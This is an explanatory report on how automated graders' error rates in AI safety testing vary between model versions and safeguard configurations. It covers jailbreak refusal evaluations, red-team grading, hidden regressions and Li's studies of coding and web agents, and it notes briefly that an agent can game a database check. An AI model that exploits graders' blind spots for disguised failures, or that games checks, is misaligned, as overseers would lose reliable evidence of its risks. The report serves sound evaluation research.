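# Grader error that shifts between model versions and safeguard configurations

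## What is a grader's error rate, and why might it not stay fixed?

In the safety testing of generative AI, a grader (often called a judge) is an automated procedure, usually a language model or a classifier, that labels each output of a system as a failure or as acceptable. Testers need graders because the outputs are open-ended and have no answer key. A chatbot asked for help with a cyberattack may refuse, refuse and then help anyway, or give instructions that look complete but don't work, and no list of keywords sorts these cases reliably. People can sort them, but they are slow and expensive, and a single test run may produce thousands of outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe language models as a low-cost and scalable alternative to human evaluation, but show that the raw score from such a grader generally differs from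 the true score unless the grader is perfect.

Developers use the rates that grading produces to compare one version of a system with the next. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations (attempts to get a model past its safeguards), against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures depend on a grading procedure that decided whether each response counted as a refusal. If that procedure erred more often on one model's responses than on the other's, part of the gap comes from grading error.

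Graders usually label the outputs of a safeguard configuration rather than a model alone. A configuration is a particular combination of model, refusal training, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and filters on inputs and outputs. Configurations change quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who adds every newly found jailbreak to the training data and updates both the assistant and its filters every 24 hours. A grader checked on Monday's outputs would be labelling the outputs of a different system by Friday.

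Graded rates matter most where they support a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the technique in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written it into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases rely on tests at the point of deployment, whereas an aerospace engineer would also argue from design decisions made years before. If they are right, AI safety cases depend more on test results, and therefore on graders. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, a red team (people whose job is to evade the safeguards) tries to get harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer grades each response from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the model without safeguards. The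 developer uses the grades to plot how much effort evasion takes, then uses that curve to estimate risk, which must stay below a threshold. A grader that misses failures makes evasion look harder than it is. Yet the outline of the argument does not include accurate grading among its four conditions for calling the main evaluation conservative, which are representative requests, test safeguards that are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, a red team more competent than the novices it represents, and a model that behaves in the test as it does in use.

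### Counting the errors

Measuring how often a grader errs requires reference labels, which are treated as correct. These can come from human experts or automated checks. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of graders for AI agents, Li (2026) used three sources: whether a code repository's tests pass after an agent's patch, whether a customer-service agent left the database in the right state, and expert judgments of agents' recorded attempts at tasks. All three can be wrong, and Li calls them reference standards rather than ground truth because software tests are noisy and a degenerate agent can game a database check.

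Suppose testers draw 1,000 outputs, and experts find that 40 of them are true failures. The grader labels the same 1,000.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable output | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, here 950 of 960, or about 99%. The 4 failures it passed are missed failures, and the 10 acceptable outputs it flagged are false alarms. The grader flags 46 outputs in all, so the flagged rate is 4.6%, while the true failure rate, or prevalence, is 4.0%. These rates are close only because the missed failures partly offset the false alarms.

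Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose flags carry no information has a J of 0. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute when failures are rare. This grader is right on 98.6% of outputs, but a grader that never flagged anything would still be right on 96%, with a J of 0.

Papers differ in which label they call "positive". This report counts a failure as positive, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Lee et al. and Li count a success as positive, so their sensitivity is the specificity in the table above, and their false positive is a missed failure. J is the same under either convention.

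The sensitivity estimate is less certain than the specificity estimate because it rests on 40 outputs rather than 960. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 77% to 96%, so a later check that found 82% would not prove that anything had changed.

### An average over one sample of failures

Even with unlimited labels, though, the 90% would describe the grader only on these particular failures. Suppose 30 of the 40 were blatant (plain step-by-step instructions) and the grader caught all of them. The other 10 were disguised, with the harmful content inside a story or a code comment, and the grader caught 6, for a total of 36. A new version of the system also produces 40 failures in 1,000 outputs, but 10 are blatant and 30 are disguised. The same grader, with the same prompt and weights, again catches all of the blatant failures and 60% of the disguised ones, but that now totals 28, so its sensitivity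 drops from 90% to 70%.

In general, sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the share of one type of failure that the grader flags and each w is that type's share of all failures. The w terms depend on the system under test, so a new version can change them even if the grader stays the same. A new version can also add a type of failure that was absent from the validation sample, so its s is unknown. For example, in 2026 OpenAI saw new types of failure during limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. Its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The gap was in the evaluations as a whole, not specifically in a grader.

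Specificity is also an average, taken over acceptable outputs. A grader can more easily pass a flat refusal than a careful answer that covers the harmless part of a dangerous question. A model version that gives more of these careful answers may therefore draw more false alarms, even if it behaves well.

### The medical precedent

Medicine met this problem decades earlier, since a diagnostic test is also a cheap substitute for a slower, more trusted procedure. Students are commonly taught, as in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, that sensitivity and specificity are "inherently stable measures of test performance", with exceptions left to more advanced courses. One argument for this is that sensitivity is usually defined as the share of people with the disease who test positive, so adding healthy people to a sample cannot change it. But that definition doesn't specify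 which population those people come from, which is the main objection to it in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*.

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. Part of their answer was that a test can seem more accurate than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer. They also warned against letting the test result influence the diagnosis it is checked against, or the reverse. Similarly, in AI testing, an annotator who sees the grader's verdict before writing the reference label may go along with it.

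Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the mechanism behind the narrow-range problem in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined by a cut-off on the scale of blood glucose, and measurement error is most likely to change the diagnosis when a patient's true value is near that cut-off. A test therefore does worst on borderline patients, and its sensitivity depends on how many of the sick are borderline. In simulations of two populations, each with 20% of people ill, sensitivity was 85% where many people had values near the cut-off and 98% where few did. Similarly, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where almost everyone is either plainly pregnant or plainly not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

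Real tests also behave this way. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* examines a urine dipstick for urinary tract infection. Its sensitivity was 92% among 107 patients with a high prior probability of infection, many of whom had the characteristic symptoms, but only 56% among 259 patients with a lower prior probability. The second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3% to 79%, but that whole interval is below the first group's, which starts at 82%.

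The broadest evidence comes from *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy. The studies within each meta-analysis were sorted by how common the disease was. In the top quarter, the odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times those in the bottom quarter, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times. An earlier and much smaller review, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a significant association in about one in three of 23 meta-analyses. A change in prevalence does not by itself alter sensitivity or specificity mathematically. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence stands in for severity, since patients at specialist clinics are often both more likely to be ill and more obviously ill, but they cannot rule out other causes such as imperfect reference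 tests. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews behind their data explicitly discussed the effect of prevalence.

The same reasoning applies to AI, although these numbers do not. An AI output can also be close to or far from whatever line separates a failure from an acceptable answer, and a safeguard that removes the blatant failures would leave the grader with the borderline ones.

### System, grader or tasks

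When a grader's measured accuracy changes between two rounds of testing, the cause may be the system being graded, the grader or the test tasks. These causes are easy to confuse because they all affect the same number.

In the case of the blatant and disguised failures, the system changes and produces new outputs, while the grader and tasks stay the same. Li isolated this kind of change by having the same graders assess 35 coding-agent submissions on the same 250 software issues.

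A grader changes when a provider updates the model behind an interface, or when someone edits the grading prompt or moves a threshold. The grader may then flag a stored output that it used to pass. Testers can look for this by re-scoring an anchor set, a frozen set of outputs with reference labels. Li notes that because those outputs are frozen, the check cannot detect errors that the grader makes only on outputs from a new version of the tested model. Testers also don't fully control a grader that they rent. During Li's study, one provider stopped returning verdicts from one of the four graders, so the main analysis used the other three.

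The tasks change when testers add harder prompts or a new category of harm. Even the old model version would then fail in different ways if testers ran it again, so the old error rates would not describe the new test.

Grader error is differential if its rates depend on which system produced the output, and non-differential if they are the same for all the systems being compared. The distinction comes from epidemiologists, who have long known that non-differential error shrinks the measured difference between two groups, while differential error can increase or decrease it.

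A single overall score can hide differences in a grader's error rate between groups. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, put questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists to six models under six prompt conditions, and checked an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims. Over 288 responses, the scorer's F1, a common summary of how well flags match true cases, was 0.916 out of 1. Its false-alarm rate was 2.6% (1 in 38) under one prompt condition and 33.3% (7 in 21) under another, a difference that the F1 alone could not reveal. The counts are small, and a joint test did not reject equal rates (p = 0.105), so some of the difference may be chance. The reference labels also came from another language model, and the study compared error rates across prompts, not model versions.

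A grader's overall error rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a grader catches 95% of failures on malware prompts and 60% on chemistry prompts, whichever version wrote the output. If the old version fails mostly on malware and the new one mostly on chemistry, the grader's overall sensitivity is lower for the new version. In Li's terms, the error is conditionally non-differential (the same for both versions once the task and the true label are held constant) but not marginally so (the overall rates differ). The reverse can also happen, when a grader is harsher on one version for some tasks and more lenient on it for others, and the differences cancel in the overall rates. Distinguishing a shift in task mix from a grader that treats the versions differently matters for repairing the grader, but both are equally harmful to someone who only wants to reuse the last version's 90%.

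## How does a change in grader error distort a failure rate or a comparison?

A grader flags some true failures and some acceptable outputs, and the flagged rate counts both. Let p be the true failure rate, q the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A share p of all outputs are failures, and the grader flags a fraction Se of those. The other 1 − p are acceptable, and the grader flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives

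q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and a system fails 4% of the time, the flagged rate q is 0.036 + 0.0096, or 4.56%. Rearranging the equation gives q = (1 − Sp) + J·p, where J is Youden's J, so q rises linearly with p from the false-alarm rate, with slope J. With this grader, a system that never failed would have a flagged rate of 1%, and each extra percentage point of true failures would add only 0.89 points.

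*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the same equation for the share of correct answers. An imperfect grader's errors cancel at only one true failure rate, about 9% here. The grader overstates failure rates below that point and understates those above it. The distortion is larger for Lee and colleagues' example grader, which misses 30% of failures and flags 10% of acceptable outputs. It would report a failure rate of 11.2% for a system that fails 2% of the time, and 40% for one that fails half the time.

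A change in the grader's error rates changes the flagged rate q even if the true failure rate p stays the same. A fall in sensitivity lowers q by the size of the fall times p, and a fall in specificity raises q by the size of the fall times 1 − p. At a 4% failure rate, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 lowers q from 4.56% to 3.76%, while a fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.97 raises it from 4.56% to 6.48%. When failures are rare, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can therefore change q more than a large rise in the share of failures missed, although missed failures are usually the more dangerous error.

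### The difference between two versions

Now suppose testers run an old and a new version and compare the flagged rates. Let D be the true difference, p_new − p_old. If the grader had the same error rates on both versions, the new version's flagged rate would be (1 − Sp_old) + J_old·p_new, which is J_old·D higher than the old version's. The actual flagged rate differs from this by however much the error rates have changed:

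δ = (Se_new − Se_old)·p_new + (Sp_old − Sp_new)(1 − p_new).

Adding the two steps gives

q_new − q_old = J_old·D + δ.

The first term is the true difference, shrunk. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968) found in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* that the apparent difference between two groups is never larger than the true one, and that it points the right way as long as each type of error affects fewer than half of the cases. The shrinkage does make a study less likely to detect a real difference. The findings about size and direction assume that the error rates are the same in the two groups, so that δ is zero. They also describe the average result, and sampling noise can still push any single comparison either way.

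Shrinkage affects ratios more than differences, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates. Suppose an update really halves failures, from 4% to 2%. With the grader above, the flagged rates are 4.56% and 2.78%, so failures seem to fall by 39%. If specificity were 0.95 for both versions, the rates would be 8.4% and 6.7%, and failures would seem to fall by only 20%. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a teaching page on medical statistics, similarly warns that a 5% fall in specificity could leave an observed risk ratio of just 1.2 for an outcome that affects about 5% of people.

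The second term, δ, can shrink a real difference further, exaggerate it, reverse it, or create one where none exists. *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), includes an example. Firefighters tend to get more medical screening than the general population, so a study may find more prostate cancer among them even if they don't develop it more often. Similarly, if a new model version failed as often as the old one but stated the harmful content more plainly, the grader would flag more of its failures and the new version would look worse.

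Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977) worked out this algebra for medical studies. Li and Crayton both credit them and restate it for language-model graders. Li also credits *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) with a proof that a grader whose bias depends on the model can reverse a ranking.

### A hidden regression

The flagged rates put two versions in the wrong order when δ has the opposite sign to D and is larger in size than J_old·D. Suppose the old version fails 4% of the time and the new one 6%. The grader's specificity is 0.99 for both, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one. For 10,000 outputs from each version, the expected counts are:

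| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 400 | 600 |
| True failures that the grader flags | 360 | 330 |
| Acceptable outputs that the grader flags | 96 | 94 |
| All flags | 456 (4.56%) | 424 (4.24%) |
| Missed failures | 40 | 270 |

The new version fails 50% more often than the old one, but its flagged rate is lower. In the decomposition, J_old·D is 0.89 × 2, or +1.78 points, and δ is (0.55 − 0.90) × 6, or −2.10 points, so the flagged rate falls by 0.32 points. The number of failures the grader misses rises almost sevenfold.

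The regression disappears once sensitivity falls to about 0.60, before it reaches 0.55, because the two flagged rates are equal when 0.06·Se_new + 0.0094 = 0.0456. The grader described earlier caught every blatant failure but only 60% of disguised ones. If all of the new version's failures were disguised, that grader would flag 4.54% of its outputs, and testers would conclude that nothing had changed.

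Running more tests makes this worse, because a larger sample reduces random noise but does not change δ. With 10,000 outputs per version, a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.9 to +0.2 points, so a careful team would report no clear difference. With 100,000, it runs from about −0.5 to −0.1 points, and the same team would report a statistically significant improvement.

A much smaller change in the grader can hide an improvement in the same way. Suppose the new version fails 3% of the time but gives more careful partial answers, which the grader sometimes mistakes for failures. If specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.975 and sensitivity stays at 0.90, the flagged rate rises from 4.56% to about 5.1%. Even a fall to 0.98 would make the better version look slightly worse. A developer who trusted these numbers would have a reason to discard the update, or to train the next version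 to refuse more.

### Why close comparisons are the most exposed

As two versions get closer in quality, J_old·D shrinks towards zero. δ need not shrink, because it depends on how the outputs look to the grader, and two versions can fail equally often in very different ways. If J_old is 0.89 and the true difference is 10 points, an opposing δ has to exceed 8.9 points to reverse the sign of the measured difference. If the true difference is half a point, a δ of just over 0.45 points is enough. Successive versions are often close, and in Li's study of coding agents, half of the version pairs differed by less than five points.

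In Fiedler's example of a near-tie, two graders marked answers from two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than Qwen's, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 4.6 and 3.8 points lower, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Comparing each grader's J between the two models would not have revealed the problem, since neither grader's J differed detectably.

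The graders were much worse in biology. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. The graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 and 0.18), though they did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). If Qwen is treated as the old version, J is still low enough that Gemma's lead, which was not especially narrow, contributes only about 2 points to the first term of the decomposition. δ must therefore be roughly 14 points against Gemma. These were two unrelated models, and successive versions of one model may well be easier to compare fairly.

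Graders can show an improvement that software tests do not. One of Li's pairs compared an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a high-effort successor that had a changed scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. In the software tests, the share of issues solved changed by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but two of the three graders showed clear improvements, of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

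When specificity is the same for both versions and only sensitivity has changed, whether their measured order reverses depends on the ratio of their true failure rates rather than the gap between them. A new version that fails more often will appear to fail less often if J_new/J_old is less than p_old/p_new, where p is the true failure rate and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore stays visible until J halves, while a rise from 20% to 21% disappears if J falls by about 5%.

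### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Testers often justify a grader with one number for all the outputs it has labelled. Suppose a team checks the grader from the hidden regression against reference labels for all 20,000 outputs. It missed 310 failures and raised 190 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97.5%. The team would report this reassuring figure in the same document as a comparison that gets the direction of the change wrong.

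To see what is missing, Crayton works with signed bias, the amount by which false alarms raise a flagged rate minus the amount by which missed failures lower it:

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)·p.

The error in a comparison equals the difference between the two values of b. In the hidden regression, b is +0.56 points for the old version and −1.76 for the new one, a difference of −2.32 points, so a true change of +2 points appears as −0.32. Pooled accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms across both versions, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors or which version they came from.

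Even when a grader has the same error rates on two systems, its bias differs between them if their true failure rates differ. With sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.99, the measured failure rate of a system that fails 4% of the time is 0.56 points too high, because its many acceptable outputs can draw false alarms. The measured rate of a system that fails 40% of the time is 3.4 points too low, because the grader has many failures to miss. The true gap of 36 points therefore appears as 32. This is the shrinkage from the first term of the decomposition, and it cannot by itself reverse the order of the two systems.

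Crayton also measured the effect on a real comparison. The scorer with the pooled F1 of 0.916 labelled responses to 300 matched cases, each run with a neutral follow-up prompt and with one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels (interval −3.2 to +7.8), so there may have been no rise. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons from the same audit, however, the scorer and the reference labels agreed on the direction of the difference.

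Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on which outputs the testers sampled. On a separate set of 550 responses, chosen to include more difficult cases, Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669. F1 also changes with the failure rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because it is calculated partly from precision, the share of flags that are real failures. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that, for the best grader it tested on clinical errors, only 25% of warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a fault, compared with 63% if 5% did. A safeguard that removes most failures would therefore lower the grader's F1 even if its sensitivity and specificity did not change. Similarly, F1 could stay the same across two versions with different failure rates even though the grader's errors had changed.

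### Different tasks, or different verdicts on the same task

A grader's overall error rates can change between two versions because the task mix differs or because the grader treats the versions differently on the same task. Running both versions on the same prompts doesn't rule out the first cause, since they can still fail on different prompts.

A change in the types of task on which a model fails can reverse a comparison even when the grader favours neither version. The earlier grader catches 95% of failures on malware prompts and 60% on chemistry prompts. Suppose it also passes 99% of acceptable outputs on both types, and both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Its J is then 0.94 for malware and 0.59 for chemistry. If the new version fixes 20 malware failures and introduces 30 chemistry failures, the fixes remove 20 × 0.94 = 18.8 flags on average, and the new failures add 30 × 0.59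 = 17.7. The flagged count therefore falls by about one on average, even though the new version has ten more failures.

Tasks where both versions fail, or both succeed, contribute nothing to this difference on average, because the grader's errors on them cancel. Li concludes more generally that a comparison depends on the grader's J on the tasks where the outcomes differ, not on its average J. The grader may also perform worst on those tasks. In Li's analysis of expert-labeled web agent tasks, the average J was 0.55 where the two agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 where they matched. Some of that gap may come from mistakes in the expert labels, which are likely to be more common on tasks where the outcomes seem to differ.

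Testers can detect that the grader treats the two versions differently only by comparing its verdicts on the same task with the same true outcome. If both versions give a harmful answer to one chemistry prompt, and the grader would flag the old version's answer 80% of the time and the new version's 50%, the task cannot explain the difference. Testers could correct the flagged rates for a change in task mix by using separate error rates for malware and chemistry, measured on the old version. However, they cannot learn from old-version labels alone, no matter how many they have, that the grader treats the new version differently.

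Li estimated the size of both parts of the error. For every pair of coding agents, Li predicted the graders' verdicts from how they had judged other agents with the same outcome on the same issue. The error in that predicted comparison, which includes ordinary shrinkage, averaged 3.5 points in absolute value. The remaining error, specific to the agents being compared, averaged 6.4 points. The total error averaged only 3.8 points, so the two parts must often have had opposite signs. For the web agents, the two parts were closer in size, averaging 4.6 and 4.0 points.

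The same study shows why a reversed difference is weak evidence that a grader treats two versions differently. Across 20 pairs of coding agents and three graders, 11 of the 60 graded differences (18%) had the wrong sign. Li then simulated graders with no agent-specific error by shuffling verdicts among agents that had the same outcome on the same issue. These simulated graders got the sign wrong 21% of the time, so task mix and sampling noise are enough to produce wrong signs at about the observed rate when versions are close. No grader turned a statistically clear improvement into a statistically clear decline, but in eight of the 60 comparisons, the grader's verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement where the software tests could not establish one.

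## How much does a fixed grader's error vary between versions of a system?

In the hidden regression above, a drop in the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to about 0.60 hid a 50% rise in failures. Whether sensitivity moves that far between real versions has to be measured, but most researchers who have checked graders against reference labels compared unrelated systems, such as models from different companies. Li's study of coding agents is the main exception. It counts software patches that don't work as failures, rather than harmful outputs, so its numbers don't carry over directly to safeguards, but it shows what happens to an unchanged grader's errors when the system changes.

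### Thirty-five coding agents on the same 250 issues

Li took the agents from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and writes a patch, and the benchmark runs the project's tests to check whether the patch resolves the issue. The patches are public, so Li could grade them without rerunning the agents. Li considered only submissions built on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that has been run with many models, and 35 of the 48 had complete enough records. According to the tests, these agents resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the 250 issues Li sampled.

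Before collecting any verdicts on these patches, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed the scaffold, the reasoning effort, the model variant or a combination of these. Four language models then graded the patches. Each saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the agent's name. The main results leave out one grader, Claude Opus 5.5, because its provider stopped returning verdicts about seven-eighths of the way through.

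How many failures each grader missed depended heavily on which agent had written the patches:

| Grader | Median missed-failure rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three graders, missed 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's. Sampling noise explains only a small part of this gap. The weakest agent had about 200 failed patches to check and the strongest had about 56, which makes the grader's miss rate on the strongest agent uncertain by roughly ten points either way. But these are the extremes among 35 agents of very different ability, and the miss rates for two successive versions of one system would usually be much closer.

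### Testing whether errors depend on the agent

The agents failed on different issues, which could explain part of the range. Li therefore needed a test that held the issue and the outcome constant.

Suppose that, for one issue, 12 of the 35 patches fail the tests and the grader accepts 7 of those 12. If its errors depend only on the issue and on whether a patch works, any 7 of the 12 agents were equally likely to get the acceptances. For every issue, Li shuffled the verdicts among the agents whose patches failed and, separately, among those whose patches worked. After each shuffle of all the issues, Li measured how much the acceptance rate varied between agents. If the real variation is larger than in nearly all of the shuffles, the verdicts must depend on something about the agents' patches other than the issue and whether the patch works.

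For all three graders, the real variation was larger than in any of 9,999 shuffles (p = 0.0001). Li also ran the test on simulated data. When simulated agents differed only in which tasks they failed, the test gave a false signal in about 5% of runs, as it should. It detected agent-specific error in 82% of runs when missed failures rose with an agent's ability, but in none when they fell with ability. The statistic pools working and failed patches, so in the second case the two effects offset each other. A second statistic, which keeps working and failed patches apart, detected both patterns in about 60% of runs. On the real patches, it also rejected the hypothesis that errors were equal across agents for all three graders.

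The test was also positive for all four graders on a smaller set of customer-service conversations from two agents. One of the graders confidently preferred the agent that had done worse.

### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

The shuffling test shows that errors depend on the agent, but not which agents benefit. Earlier results on web agents suggested that graders would miss more failures from more capable agents, and Li recorded this prediction before reading any of the coding verdicts.

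To test it, Li measured how much more or less often the grader accepted each agent's failed patches than other agents' failed patches for the same issues. The rank correlation between this difference and the agent's success rate was 0.76 with GPT-5 mini as the grader, 0.83 with Gemini and 0.87 with GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. The difference was 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the less capable half.

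The graders also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, which reduced false alarms, but missed failures rose faster than false alarms fell. Youden's J, which measures how well a grader tells good patches from bad ones, therefore fell as capability rose, with a mean rank correlation of −0.75. General leniency towards strong agents would not explain all of this decline.

Li later repeated the analysis on eight configurations of OpenHands, a different family of coding agents. The mean rank correlation was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.91 whichever configuration Li left out. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to mini-SWE-agent. The follow-up is weaker evidence about other kinds of task, because it reused the same 250 issues and three graders, and Li designed it after seeing the first result. The eight configurations also differ in model, date and computing budget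 as well as capability, so the correlation does not show that capability causes the errors.

Faulty tests could produce the same pattern if they rejected good patches from strong agents more often than from weak ones, because a grader that rightly accepted those patches would appear to miss failures. To check this, Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, 489 patches, each with the project maintainers' own fix and tests. GPT-5.5 disputed 41 (23%) of the 175 sampled test failures that most of the graders had accepted, which casts a lot of doubt on the reference labels. However, it did not dispute strong agents' failures more often than weak agents', and adjusting for the disputes lowered the average missed-failure rates by only 2 to 4 points. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the graders, and the two human reviewers Li planned to use had not yet labelled any patches.

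Among web agents, graders had missed more failures on tasks that other agents solved, perhaps because a failed attempt at an easier task comes closer to success. Li expected the same for code but found the opposite. The missed-failure rate was 38 to 48 points lower, depending on the grader, on issues that every other agent solved than on issues that no other agent solved. The difference was still 20 to 24 points after Li allowed for differences between agents and between repositories. A team that knows only how hard its tasks are therefore cannot predict even whether its grader's errors will rise or fall.

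### Effects on version comparisons

The link between grader error and capability matters for version comparisons because new versions are usually more capable. If a grader misses a larger share of the better version's failures, it will exaggerate the improvement. Shrinkage makes the improvement look smaller than it is.

Both effects were large in Li's 20 pairs. According to the tests, the share of issues resolved was about 6 points higher for the new versions on average. The graders' median J values were only 0.19 to 0.38, so without differential error they would have shown an improvement of only about 2 points. Differential error added 6.8 points on average (interval 5.8 to 7.7), so the graders overstated the improvement by 2.8 points overall (interval 1.6 to 4.2).

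This average looks reassuring only because two large errors nearly cancel, which they cannot do when two versions are equally good.

After adjusting for the number of tests, Li detected a differential part in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%) between three graders and 20 pairs. The rate was about 1% for simulated graders whose errors did not depend on the agent. The other 28 comparisons may also have a differential part, since it typically had to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A majority vote of the three graders still had a detectable differential part in 11 of the 20 pairs.

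Li then applied a rule for decisions a developer might make. A new version counts as better or worse only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, and otherwise the comparison is inconclusive. Using the graders' verdicts instead of the tests changed the decision in 11 of the 60 comparisons. Eight were the unconfirmed upgrades mentioned earlier, and in the other three the grader missed an improvement that the tests confirmed.

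Five of those eight overconfident upgrades come from two version pairs, so the eight are not independent mistakes. All three graders judged Claude Opus 4.5 to be better than Opus 4 by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points (interval −1.2 to +8.9). Two graders also declared an upgrade for the high-effort successor to the Sonnet 4.5 agent described earlier. In six of the eight cases, the tests' best estimate was also an improvement, but too small to be sure of.

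Differential error did not make wrong decisions more frequent. The real graders disagreed with the tests in 18% of comparisons, while simulated graders with the same accuracy but no agent-specific error disagreed in about 33%. A non-differential grader often shrinks a real improvement until it is no longer statistically clear. This happened less with the real graders because their differential error usually pushed in the same direction as the true change, but their results sometimes overstated it. For a developer deciding whether to release an update, an unjustified finding of improvement may do more harm than an inconclusive result.

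The study doesn't show how often a grader hides a regression, because none of the 20 pairs had a statistically clear decline. The largest measured drop was 6.0 points, when GPT-5 mini moved to a new release of the scaffold, and Li classed it as inconclusive. If the link with capability also holds for declines, a grader would tend to exaggerate an ordinary regression, since it catches more of a weaker agent's failures. The more worrying case is a version that becomes more capable while failing more often on the property under test. This can happen in safety testing, where a more capable model may also be easier to persuade to give harmful answers, but not in Li's data, where capability is the share of issues resolved.

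The study has several limitations. Li is its only author and had substantial help with the design, code and analysis from GPT-6 Sol, which was also one of the graders. The plan, code and individual verdicts are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis or confirm that the predictions came before the data. When Li submitted the same patches again, only 88% to 92% of each grader's verdicts matched the originals. All the version pairs are public releases, which may differ from each other more than the builds a developer compares internally from week to week.

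### Smaller effects among web agents

The web agents behind Li's prediction carry out tasks in a browser. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 recorded attempts by agents built on four language models, and an expert reviewed each one. They found that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to report too few successes, which in this report's terms means they raise many false alarms.

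Li reanalysed 1,106 of the attempts using the dataset's existing verdicts from 15 graders. All 15 missed failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. They all missed failures by Llama 3.3, the least successful agent, less often than other agents', by 6.7 points on average. The direction matches the coding results, but the differences are much smaller, and a rank correlation over four agents could easily arise by chance (p = 0.17).

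Other measures also suggested a milder problem. The shuffling test found agent-dependent errors for only 5 of the 14 graders based on language models, fewer than the half Li had required in advance. Li detected error that differed between agents in 10 of 90 comparisons, 8 of which involved Llama. The graders' decisions differed from the experts' in 29 comparisons, while about 45 would be expected from graders with no agent-specific error. In 27 of the 29, the experts' labels showed a clear difference and the grader's were inconclusive. A developer relying on these graders would mainly have missed real differences.

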